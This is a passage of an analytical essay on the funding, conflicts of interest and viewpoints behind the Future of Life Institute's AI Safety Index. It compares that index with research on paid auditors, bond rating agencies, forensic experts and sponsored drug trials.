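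The tax filings don't support that description of FLI's finances as a whole. FLI received about $13.5 million in contributions from all donors from 2014 to 2020. Even if Musk had given all of it, that would be only 2% of what FLI received in 2021. Musk can't have been an important direct donor since the Index began either, because FLI received only $86,620 from outside its related organisations in 2024 and $36,821 in 2025. FLI's policy against company donations doesn't mention individuals who own AI companies, so Musk could give again under the rule as written.

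Future of Life Institute reports that in July 2026 xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F, while OpenAI came second. A panel loyal to Musk would have favoured xAI and marked down OpenAI. Loyalty could still have kept xAI's score from being even lower, but it was already only 0.65.

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profit critics as part of its legal fight with Musk, to find out whether he was backing them. The groups included Encode, whose founder, Sneha Revanur, grades companies for the Index, and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Both said Musk did not fund them. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while California was debating SB-53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case, so it was reasonable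 to ask who funded it.

A company can reasonably ask who funds an opponent in court, but a subpoena is expensive for a small non-profit to answer, and issuing one isn't evidence that the company's suspicion is true. The brief matters more for the Index than the suspected funding, because Encode publicly opposed OpenAI in a legal dispute and its president then helped grade OpenAI.

### Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic

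Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is a more serious conflict of interest. He co-founded Skype and FLI, has donated to FLI and has been on its board from the start. In May 2021 Anthropic announced that he had led its first large funding round, of $124 million. It didn't say how much of that was his own money, and the size of any stake he still holds is not public. Investors now value Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a 1% stake would be worth billions.

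The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that Tallinn is only one of its five board members and must follow its conflict-of-interest policy like the others. On the same page, FLI lists Anthropic among the companies whose donations it refuses, but doesn't mention that Tallinn has invested in Anthropic. The omission is odd because FLI refuses those donations to protect its independence.

Any bias from the investment would raise Anthropic's grade, and Anthropic has come first in all four editions. Its grades are therefore consistent with bias, unlike xAI's, but Anthropic could also have earned first place. In July 2026 it led OpenAI by 0.38 points, so favouritism would have to add more than a third of a grade to explain its lead.

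*He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) describes Tallinn as an early investor in DeepMind, which Google later bought, and an early backer of OpenAI. Including Anthropic, he has therefore supported all of the top three companies in the Index. One innocent explanation is that Tallinn looked for founders who talked about the dangers of AI, and that these founders were also more likely to build companies with safety teams and frameworks. The overlap between the companies he supported and those with the highest grades would then reflect how he chose companies rather than how the panel graded them.

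Tallinn doesn't grade the companies himself, so any favouritism would have to come through FLI's staff or its choice of reviewers. The panel also gave Anthropic a D+ for Existential Safety and criticised its "questionable military engagements". FLI's campaign for limits on advanced AI could cost Anthropic's investors a great deal of money. An investor trying to protect those shares would be unlikely to support the campaign unless they expected the limits to hurt Anthropic's rivals more.

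None of this rules out a small bias. FLI could make this easier to judge by publishing the size of Tallinn's stake and stating whether he takes part in decisions about the Index.

Viktoriya Krakovna's tie to Google DeepMind gets less attention. She co-founded FLI, was on its board in 2024, and has worked for years as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Any resulting bias would favour the company, but it has never come first and got a C in July 2026.

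### FLI's grants to reviewers' organisations

FLI's reviewers don't get paid for grading, but at least two of the seven lead organisations that FLI has funded.

Revanur's Encode received general support from the Future of Life Institute, whose *Encode* (2025) records a recommended grant of $250,000. The institute's tax return for 2024 also lists $2,470,096 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for several projects, including Encode. The $250,000 may be part of that sum.

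Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2024 FLI gave $365,000 to another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for its collaboration with Russell's centre, according to Siviq. Russell has also been president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which received larger sums from FLI. FLI recommended a grant of $1,850,000 to the association (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025). It announced another $1,950,000 on 17 July 2026, the month the fourth Index came out (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026).

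These are conflicts of interest, even though the money pays for the organisations' work and not for grading. The public can't see each reviewer's grades, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has to see them to calculate the averages. If a reviewer's organisation hopes for another grant, the funder therefore sees the grades that reviewer gives. FLI says it picks reviewers for their lack of conflicts of interest, but the biographies it publishes with the Index list the reviewers' posts and not the grants.

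If the grants affected grades, they would probably make them harsher, since FLI campaigns against the industry. But FLI mostly funds people who already share its concerns, as Russell and Revanur do, so harsh grades from either reviewer would be weak evidence that the grants had influenced their grading.

Two reviewers can still change the grades. If both marked every company half a grade too low in every domain, and all seven reviewers graded everything, each company's score would be about 0.14 too low. Adding that back would change five of the nine letter grades but not the order of the companies. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D, and xAI a D-. In practice, the effect on the weakest companies would be smaller, because a reviewer can't give less than an F. There is no evidence that Russell or Revanur graded this way, but the example shows why FLI should disclose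 the grants next to the grades.

The other five reviewers' organisations don't appear in FLI's list of American grants for 2024. That list wouldn't show grants from other years or money that reached a reviewer's university through an intermediary.

FLI has also had outside funders, though mostly before the Index. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, gave FLI $626,000 in general support between 2017 and 2020. Open Philanthropy's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was another early investor in Anthropic. A profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists $1.9 million in total from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away much of Tallinn's money. These sums are small compared with Buterin's gift, but they show how few people fund AI safety work. A grader that refuses money from AI companies may still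 be funded by their shareholders.

### The other graders

Unlike FLI, Common Sense Media takes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which fund its Youth AI Safety Institute, while it rates Claude and ChatGPT. Its relationship with OpenAI is older than the institute. In January 2024 the two announced a partnership to produce AI guidelines and educational material for families and teachers.

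Funding and partnerships of this kind give a grader an incentive to be lenient, but Common Sense still rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" after more than a year of partnership with OpenAI. Claude's "moderate risk" and Grok's "unacceptable risk" ratings are consistent with better treatment for funders. The difference could also be because Grok is worse for children, which is plausible given how differently the companies restrict their products. The institute's future ratings of its funders' products will be more useful evidence, especially if a rating changes soon after a company starts or stops giving.

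SaferAI has a possible conflict of interest because it does advisory work, such as helping G42 with its framework. If it hopes to do similar work for other companies, it could grade them more leniently. FLI doesn't have this incentive because it doesn't sell advice to AI companies.

The Stanford index is a university project, so its researchers' main financial interest in AI companies may be the prospect of working for them. These companies hire many of the people qualified to assess them. Kevin Klyman, for example, moved to Google. A researcher who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient long before applying. The team disclosed Klyman's move in its paper, while FLI does not do the same for the grants to its reviewers' organisations.

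AI Lab Watch avoided most of these problems by starting without funding. But it depended on one person's spare time and judgement, and few graders could cover nine companies twice a year that way.

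## Does the source of money change a rating?

A conflict of interest is a reason to suspect bias, but it isn't proof that money has changed a grade. Proof requires comparing similar raters under different funding, and the few graders of AI companies differ in too many other ways for that comparison. Researchers have made such comparisons for pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and forensic psychologists, and in all three cases ratings moved towards what the payer wanted.

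### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses its auditor and pays the fee. Under Gujarat's rules, an auditor could lose its licence for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

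In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

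The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, where 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
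|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when they worked under the new one. The drop therefore wasn't simply due to honest auditors volunteering for the new system. Plants then cut their pollution, mainly the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

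This is strong evidence that the whole package worked, but Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effect of who paid from the effects of the checks and bonuses. They doubt higher pay would have changed much without monitoring. Reported pollution jumped under the new system when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had their own effect. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants that still paid them directly. Both findings are more tentative than the main result because the researchers didn't randomise the bonuses or the checks separately.

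### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) both used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging the bonds' issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. For about four years, Moody's took money from the companies it rated while S&P still charged investors.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A general change in the economy can't easily explain this, since it would have affected Moody's ratings too.

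Jiang and colleagues report in a summary of their work that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate investors demanded by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

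An effect of that size would be enough to change some letter grades in the AI Safety Index. One step on its scale, such as from a C to a C+, is about a third of a point, so 20% of a step is about 0.07 points. Adding 0.07 to every company's July 2026 score would have raised three of the nine grades, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D-. This is not an estimate of the Index's bias, because bonds and AI companies are too different.

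Economists disagree about whether S&P's ratings got worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that the higher ratings were better informed, because a company that pays an agency may also share private information with it. In the paper's data, more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers.

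Both accounts fit the finding that ratings rose most for weaker borrowers, who had the most to gain from a lenient rating but may also have had the most to explain to an analyst. The switch in payment very probably changed the ratings, but it is less clear that it made them wrong. In Gujarat, repeat measurements settled that question. Bond researchers can at least wait to see who defaults, but a grader of AI companies has no comparable outcome to check a governance grade against.

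Other research on rating agencies suggests that payment has a smaller or less consistent effect. Covitz, at the Federal Reserve Board, studied about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P, including how far the bond market had anticipated downgrades. Conflicts of interest did not appear to have an important influence on the changes. The competing explanation was that agencies protect their reputations, because a rating is worth little once investors stop believing it.

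*Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, by Qin and Zhou, compares three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business. But he argues that removing this incentive would not by itself make ratings accurate, since an agency with no reason to inflate ratings can still be bad at assessing credit.

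### Forensic experts and the side that hires them

Courts in the United States often rely on psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is. The defence and the prosecution can each hire their own expert, and the two experts often disagree. That could be because payment changes the experts' judgement, or because lawyers choose experts who already tend to favour their side.

Daniel Murrie and colleagues separated these explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard instruments, and led some to believe they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution.

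*Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an elaborate deception. The experts, who got $400, first had two days of real training on the instruments. A few weeks later, they came back to score four cases from actual court and prison records. Before starting, each met an actor playing a lawyer for their side, who made mildly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work.

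Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, if the scores on each side follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

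UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* reports that not every expert showed bias, but most opposing pairs differed by more than chance could explain. Murrie's team later sent the participants their scores so they could compare them. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not recognise the problem in themselves, so a reviewer's sincere denial of bias is weak evidence that the reviewer is unbiased.

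The effect was larger on the PCL-R, which leaves more to the expert's judgement, than on the more structured Static-99R. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits partly through clinical inference, as Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* explains. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index choose their own weights within each domain, so their task is closer to scoring the PCL-R.

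The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of money. Besides being paid, the experts met a lawyer, heard one side's view and may have felt part of a team. All the experts were paid, so the difference between the groups came from whom they thought they were working for, including who might hire them again.

Later results are mixed. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people trained in credibility assessment to judge a child's statement in a summary of a sexual abuse case. They told each participant that he or she had been retained by the defence, the victim's side or the court. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but the defence group put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the statement than the victim's group did.

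That experiment was a weak test of financial pressure, since more than half of the participants were students and most payments were vouchers for five or seven euros. Its result still matters for the Index, because FLI's staff could emphasise evidence selectively even without setting grades. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an experiment by McAuliff and Arter, in which allegiance affected judgments particularly in ambiguous cases. If the same holds for AI companies, bias is more likely in grading a vague safety framework than a missing one.

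### Drug trials and their sponsors

The evidence from medicine covers far more studies, but it is observational. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review of 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors.

Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The data on harmful side effects were too imprecise to show a difference.

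Nobody assigned sponsors to these studies at random. Companies may mostly fund drugs they have good reason to expect will work, in which case the more favourable results would be accurate. But Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions in company-funded studies matched the studies' own results less often. Better drugs can't explain that difference, though the finding is based on only six papers.

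The usual checks on a trial's quality did not reveal the problem. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), a journal version of the review, reports that sponsored studies did as well as others on four standard checks, including how they assigned patients to treatments and whether they left out results. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment.

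A sponsor can influence a study's result before anyone analyses the data. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of the question and the design of the study among the possible ways, along with selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company could compare its new painkiller with a low dose of an old one. The comparison could be misleading even if the researchers measured everything correctly.

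A grader can bias a rating through its choice of indicators, even if a critic who checks the scores against the evidence would find no mistakes.

### What donors to a campaigning group want

In Gujarat, the bond market and drug research, payers want favourable ratings of themselves or their products. Donors to an advocacy group usually aren't the companies it grades. They want a cause to succeed, which could affect grades in several ways.

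A donor who wants limits on AI may benefit from harsh grades because they help the case for regulation. Even if the donor doesn't ask for harsh grades, staff who expect donors to judge the group by its press coverage have a financial reason to choose the harsher option in close decisions. They could add an indicator on which the whole industry does badly, or put the most alarming result at the top of the press release.

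The same donor could also want accurate grades, because companies and regulators may ignore a grader they think is rigged. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether the donor cares about next week's headlines or what companies do over several years.

Other donors might have a preferred company. A donor who wants strict regulation and owns shares in the AI developer that seems most careful could like seeing low grades for the industry and a high rank for that developer. So knowing that a grader's donor supports a cause isn't enough to predict the direction of any bias.

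Murrie's experiment, in which the supposed prosecutors got higher risk scores for offenders, is the best evidence that a payer can get harsher scores for somebody else. A campaign's donor is in a similar position to those prosecutors, but donors don't normally brief each reviewer before the grading, and FLI's reviewers don't get a fee.

The closest evidence on whether a rater favours companies its funders prefer comes from Moody's. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) studied the agency after it went public in 2000. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Both also held large stakes in companies that Moody's rated. Moody's rated those companies' bonds more favourably than S&P did, and the difference grew with the size of the stake and how long the investor had held it.

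Kedia and colleagues found that neither the companies' characteristics nor better information at Moody's explained the pattern. The study isn't an experiment, and it doesn't show that either investor asked for anything. But it makes indirect ties, such as a board member's investment in Anthropic, harder to dismiss on the grounds that the investor doesn't do the grading. A charity's staff should have less incentive to please a board member, though, because that person owns no shares in the charity, whereas Berkshire and Davis owned much of Moody's, a business run for its shareholders.

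There is less evidence about bias from good causes. In *White Hat Bias*, Cope and Allison (2009) looked for obesity research distorted in the service of "what may be perceived to be righteous ends". They examined how researchers wrote about two widely shared beliefs, that sugary drinks cause obesity and that breastfeeding protects against it.

For sugary drinks, the researchers looked at how later papers described two studies, each of which had some statistically significant findings on weight and some that weren't. Lusk explains in *Do Scientists Mislead?* that such mixed results make a useful test because later writers could choose which findings to mention. Fewer than a third of the later papers described the overall findings accurately, while more than two-thirds exaggerated the evidence against sugary drinks. These proportions come from *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage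 and breastfeeding articles*, by the American Beverage Association, which represents drinks companies and had an obvious interest in publicising the result.

Cope and Allison's *White hat bias* is evidence that people can distort research in a direction that hurts an industry. They did not compare researchers with different funding, so it isn't evidence that donors caused the distortion. They guess that the causes include righteous zeal and indignation towards industry. People can feel both without being paid, so conviction explains the findings at least as well as money does.

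Researchers can also have career reasons to favor a conclusion, even when no sponsor rewards it. *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* argues that nutrition researchers gain little from taking a position that suits the food industry, and risk stigma and exclusion from expert committees if they work with food companies. The paper calls its explanation "pure guesswork" and doesn't measure how much these penalties matter. Something similar could happen in AI safety. A lenient grader might lose standing among the people most likely to invite them onto a panel, but a researcher who hopes for a job at an AI company has the opposite incentive.

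*The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* argues that critics pay much more attention to bias in favour of industry than to similar bias without industry involvement. This criticism is reasonable and helps explain why the evidence is so lopsided. None of these studies tests whether a donor to a campaigning group affects how it rates companies. They make it plausible that such a donor could cause harsh grades, but they can't be used to estimate how harsh.

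### Three routes, and what an endowment does

Funders can affect published grades by pressuring a group over a particular grade, choosing which groups to fund, and influencing what the groups measure.

Funding puts pressure on a grader only if the grader expects its ratings to affect its income. An auditor in Gujarat could lose a client by reporting the truth, and S&P could lose fees by giving a low rating. A donor who renews a grant each year can create the same pressure, even if neither side mentions it.

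Donors can bias the published grades by choosing which groups to fund, even if the money doesn't change any group's scores. Suppose ten groups would like to grade AI companies, and their honest scores for one company are 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and so on up to 2.9. The average is 2.0, a C. If donors fund only the three harshest groups and the other seven never publish, the published average is 1.3, a D+.

Forensic experts partly select themselves by choosing which side they will work for. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was legal whether they would take capital cases from the defence, the prosecution or the court. Of these, 140 would work for any of them and 42 would take no such cases. Another 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would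 do the reverse.

The 18 respondents who would work for the defence but not the prosecution were less supportive of the death penalty, averaging 2.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.3 among those who would work for anyone. So a defence lawyer can recruit from a slightly more sympathetic pool without influencing anybody's opinion. The group of 18 is small, and most respondents were willing to work for both sides, so self-selection probably explains only a small part of the disagreement in court. Lawyers add to the disagreement by looking for experts they think will support their case.

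Donors probably look for groups that share their aims. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous will fund groups that agree, and those groups may then hire staff and invite reviewers with similar views. A sceptic who wanted to publish a rival scorecard would have to find a different donor. AI companies could easily fund one, but it would have the conflict of interest that graders like FLI try to avoid.

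A donor's influence is hardest to see from outside when it affects the choice of what to measure. A donor can fund work on catastrophic risk but not on bias in hiring software, or on published safety plans but not on the quality of a company's security. The grader may then score every indicator honestly and still produce a rating that suits the donor. Staff who share the donor's priorities can make the same choices without the donor's encouragement.

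An endowment like FLI's removes most of the financial pressure to give a particular grade, because an outside donor can't punish a lenient grade by refusing to renew a grant. Other financial interests remain, such as Lightcone's investments and FLI's grants to reviewers' organisations.

A donor picks one group over others to endow, and the endowment lets that group keep publishing for years without being chosen again. This protects a grader whose results displease its donors, which is good if the results are accurate. But it also lets a group that was too harsh from the start, or became so later, continue after its original donor has lost confidence in it.

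FLI's endowment gives its staff more freedom to choose what to measure than a group that has to justify its choices to a funder, but an endowment has no direct effect on what a grader measures. The staff could use that freedom to include an indicator that makes the industry look good, or to leave it out.

The Gujarat experiment is a reason not to expect too much from an endowment alone, because it combined steady pay from a central pool with randomly assigned auditors, surprise checks and eventually bonuses for accuracy. An endowment provides only the steady pay. It may even weaken one incentive to be accurate, because an endowed grader can lose its readers' trust and still pay its staff, whereas a rating agency would eventually lose income. FLI would still lose influence over the companies, and its leaders presumably care more about that influence than about the money.

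## Where do the graders' own views enter the grades?

FLI's endowment protects its staff from most financial pressure, so the views of the staff and reviewers are more likely than money to bias the AI Safety Index. Everyone involved has settled beliefs about how dangerous AI is, which dangers matter most and what companies ought to do. FLI and several reviewers have made theirs public.

### What FLI campaigns for

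The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed it.

FLI now wants more than a temporary pause. On 22 October 2025 it released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (Future of Life Institute, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*), meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. Many leading AI companies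 aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, according to the statement's preamble (Future of Life Institute, *Statement on Superintelligence*). FLI therefore wants to prohibit something that several of the companies it grades are trying to do.

In February 2026 FLI launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation that could spend up to $8 million, starting in five American states (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The next month FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate a declaration of 34 principles for AI. One principle is criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. After the American midterm elections, FLI's head of US policy issued a statement titled "The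 pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, 2026, *Statement*).

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) presents the Index as both impartial and a source of reputational pressure. It lists the Index beside these campaigns on its home page, although it files the Index under policy and research and the campaigns under communications. That separation has some substance because outside reviewers set the grades. But low grades for Existential Safety help FLI's case for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would end only when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, and an A in that domain would suggest that a company was getting close.

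### The seven reviewers

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a separate American non-profit, published another open letter relevant to judging the panel, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The table lists each reviewer's job, along with their positions and outside roles in the public record.

| Reviewer | Post | Public positions and roles |
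|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Assistant professor, University of Montreal | Founded the campaign group Evitable; initiated and signed the extinction statement |
| Sharon Li | Associate professor, University of Wisconsin-Madison | Signed the extinction statement |
| Tegan Maharaj | Assistant professor, HEC Montréal | Leads a lab on ecological risk and responsible AI |
| Sneha Revanur | Founder and president, Encode | Encode campaigns for AI regulation and filed a brief on Musk's side against OpenAI |
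| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement; endorsed the 2026 declaration |
| Robert Trager | Director, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Advises government and industry leaders |
| Yi Zeng | Professor, Renmin University of China | Founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; serves on a United Nations advisory body on AI |

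Signing the extinction statement is weak evidence of how someone will grade. The Center for AI Safety lists Li and Krueger among the signatories, but its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also names the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The superintelligence statement is more informative, because no corporate leader at those three companies has signed it.

Russell's support for FLI's positions is the best documented. The World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* reports that he signed the 2023 pause letter. He is also the only current reviewer FLI named when it announced the superintelligence statement. He reads that statement more mildly than its wording suggests, calling it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.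 The full list of signatories has since passed 130,000 names, so other reviewers may be on it, but FLI's biographies of the reviewers don't list who signed.

Revanur has been both an ally and a grantee of FLI. In October 2023, FLI and Encode, then called Encode Justice, published a joint letter calling for three US AI policies. The letter and Encode's court brief against OpenAI give Revanur the most visible stake in the disputes around the Index.

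The rest of the panel is more varied. FLI's biographies of Li, Maharaj and Trager mention no campaign role. Trager's advisory work could create a conflict of interest in the companies' favor if any of the graded companies receive the advice, but the biography doesn't name the recipients. Zeng probably understands the rules facing DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai better than the other reviewers. Zeng may also know people at those companies, which could make Zeng's grades better informed, more lenient or both.

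No panellist's biography describes a public sceptic about catastrophic risk, such as Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. A panel can include people of different nationalities and professions and still lack that point of view.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it doesn't define a conflict. Neither its methodology nor its reviewer biographies include a declaration of interests. Its survey already asks companies about their ties to the outsiders who test their models. FLI could ask its own reviewers similar questions and publish the answers.

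### Indicators that reward agreement with FLI

One of the ten indicators in Information Sharing is whether a company has endorsed the superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised. FLI added the indicator in the Winter 2025 edition, less than six weeks after releasing the statement. In the indicator's definition, FLI describes the statement to reviewers as an open letter with a broad coalition behind it, but doesn't mention its own role as organiser.

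The sheet lists signatures from six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed. FLI found no signatures from the other five companies.

A company might oppose the ban because it thinks governments couldn't enforce it, or because it expects less careful developers to ignore it. That company would miss this credit no matter how much it disclosed about its models. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, getting an F instead of an A on this one would lower the overall score by about 0.07 points, which is more than OpenAI needed for a C+.

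FLI put the indicator in a domain that is supposed to measure how openly companies share information, but the case for the indicator is an argument about policy. A company could lose a great deal by supporting a ban on its own most ambitious product, so a signature from its leadership would be better evidence of caution than a reassuring blog post.

Another indicator in the same domain credits companies for answering FLI's survey. This is easier to defend, because FLI publishes the answers in full and the public learns from them. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, used the survey to give details of whistleblowing policies they hadn't published. But a company that refuses to answer because it distrusts FLI misses the credit and can also leave gaps in the evidence for other indicators. The credit also doesn't require a complete answer. FLI records Z.ai's response as submitted, although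 Z.ai skipped the section on whistleblowing.

Reviewers may have given little weight to the survey and statement indicators. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive signed the statement. The company has also signed the safety commitments from the Seoul summit. Alibaba has done none of these things, but both companies got a D for Information Sharing. Their scores could still have differed slightly within that grade.

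Two broader indicators may matter more. One credits leaders for speaking often, specifically and prominently about AI's potential for catastrophe. The other covers what companies do about safety regulation, and on the domain's grading scale only companies that publicly advocate stronger standards earn an A. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", and reviewers described Mistral as the most dismissive company. Mensch may be saying what he sincerely believes, but under the scale, playing down the risks counts as poor information sharing.

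FLI includes these indicators because companies know more than anyone else about their own systems, so what they tell the public and lawmakers affects how well society prepares. A company's lobbying also helps readers judge whether it means what it promises. A developer that commits to testing its models and then opposes a law requiring the tests gives people reason to doubt the commitment.

### A sixth of the score for Existential Safety

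The Existential Safety domain grades companies on how prepared they are for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It has the same weight as all nine indicators of current harm combined. The Future of Life Institute says leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy, but argues that planning for it has become a pressing need.

FLI supports that argument by citing a 2024 paper in the journal *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and others, including Russell, Krueger and Maharaj. The three know the subject well, but before they graded companies on extreme risks, they had publicly argued that companies should do more about those risks.

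FLI also built assumptions into the criteria. The main indicator is based on the premise that the assessed companies aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, or superintelligence. Mensch says he doesn't believe in AGI. From his point of view, Mistral doesn't need a plan for controlling superintelligence. Mistral and five other companies got an F in the domain.

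An A requires a strategy with "quantitative safeguards", which is close to the demand in the 2023 letter that advanced systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI found no public plan at any of the nine companies that put numbers on the chance of losing control, so no company could earn an A on FLI's scale. FLI also decides which research counts towards the domain. It counts work on understanding a model's internal workings but not papers on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

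A developer that focuses on present-day problems could therefore do well in Current Harms and still fail in this domain. Whether that is unfair depends on how likely superintelligence is, which researchers dispute. The domain makes up a sixth of the score, which takes weight away from more useful measures if the danger is remote, but may be too little if the danger is as serious as Russell and Krueger think.

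The companies themselves provide the best argument for the domain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%. Graders can reasonably ask a company that believes this how it plans to avoid the catastrophe, and even someone who thinks Amodei is wrong could grade the answer. Governments have also shown more interest than FLI's remark about governance frameworks suggests. The grading sheets quote a Chinese government framework that calls for preventing a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival.

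Existential Safety and the four contested indicators in Information Sharing make up 14/60, or 23%, of the overall score under equal weighting. This is an upper estimate of how much of the score depends on agreeing with FLI, because some of these items are less controversial. Monitoring AI agents inside the company, for example, can catch ordinary mistakes as well as attempts to escape control.

### What the reviewers wrote

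In their published comments, the panel members disagree about which dangers matter most. One reviewer complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" in companies' tests and thought the tests no longer reflected real risks, including deaths. Another wanted more human uplift trials, an established kind of test, and called the lack of them "a big threat vector". A company could respond to both reviewers, but with a limited testing budget it would have to choose.

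One reviewer rejected interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a main safety strategy. According to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewer argued that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it and that interpretability aims to catch most problems when it would need to catch all of them. The reviewer also argued that looking inside the model draws attention away from how people use it.

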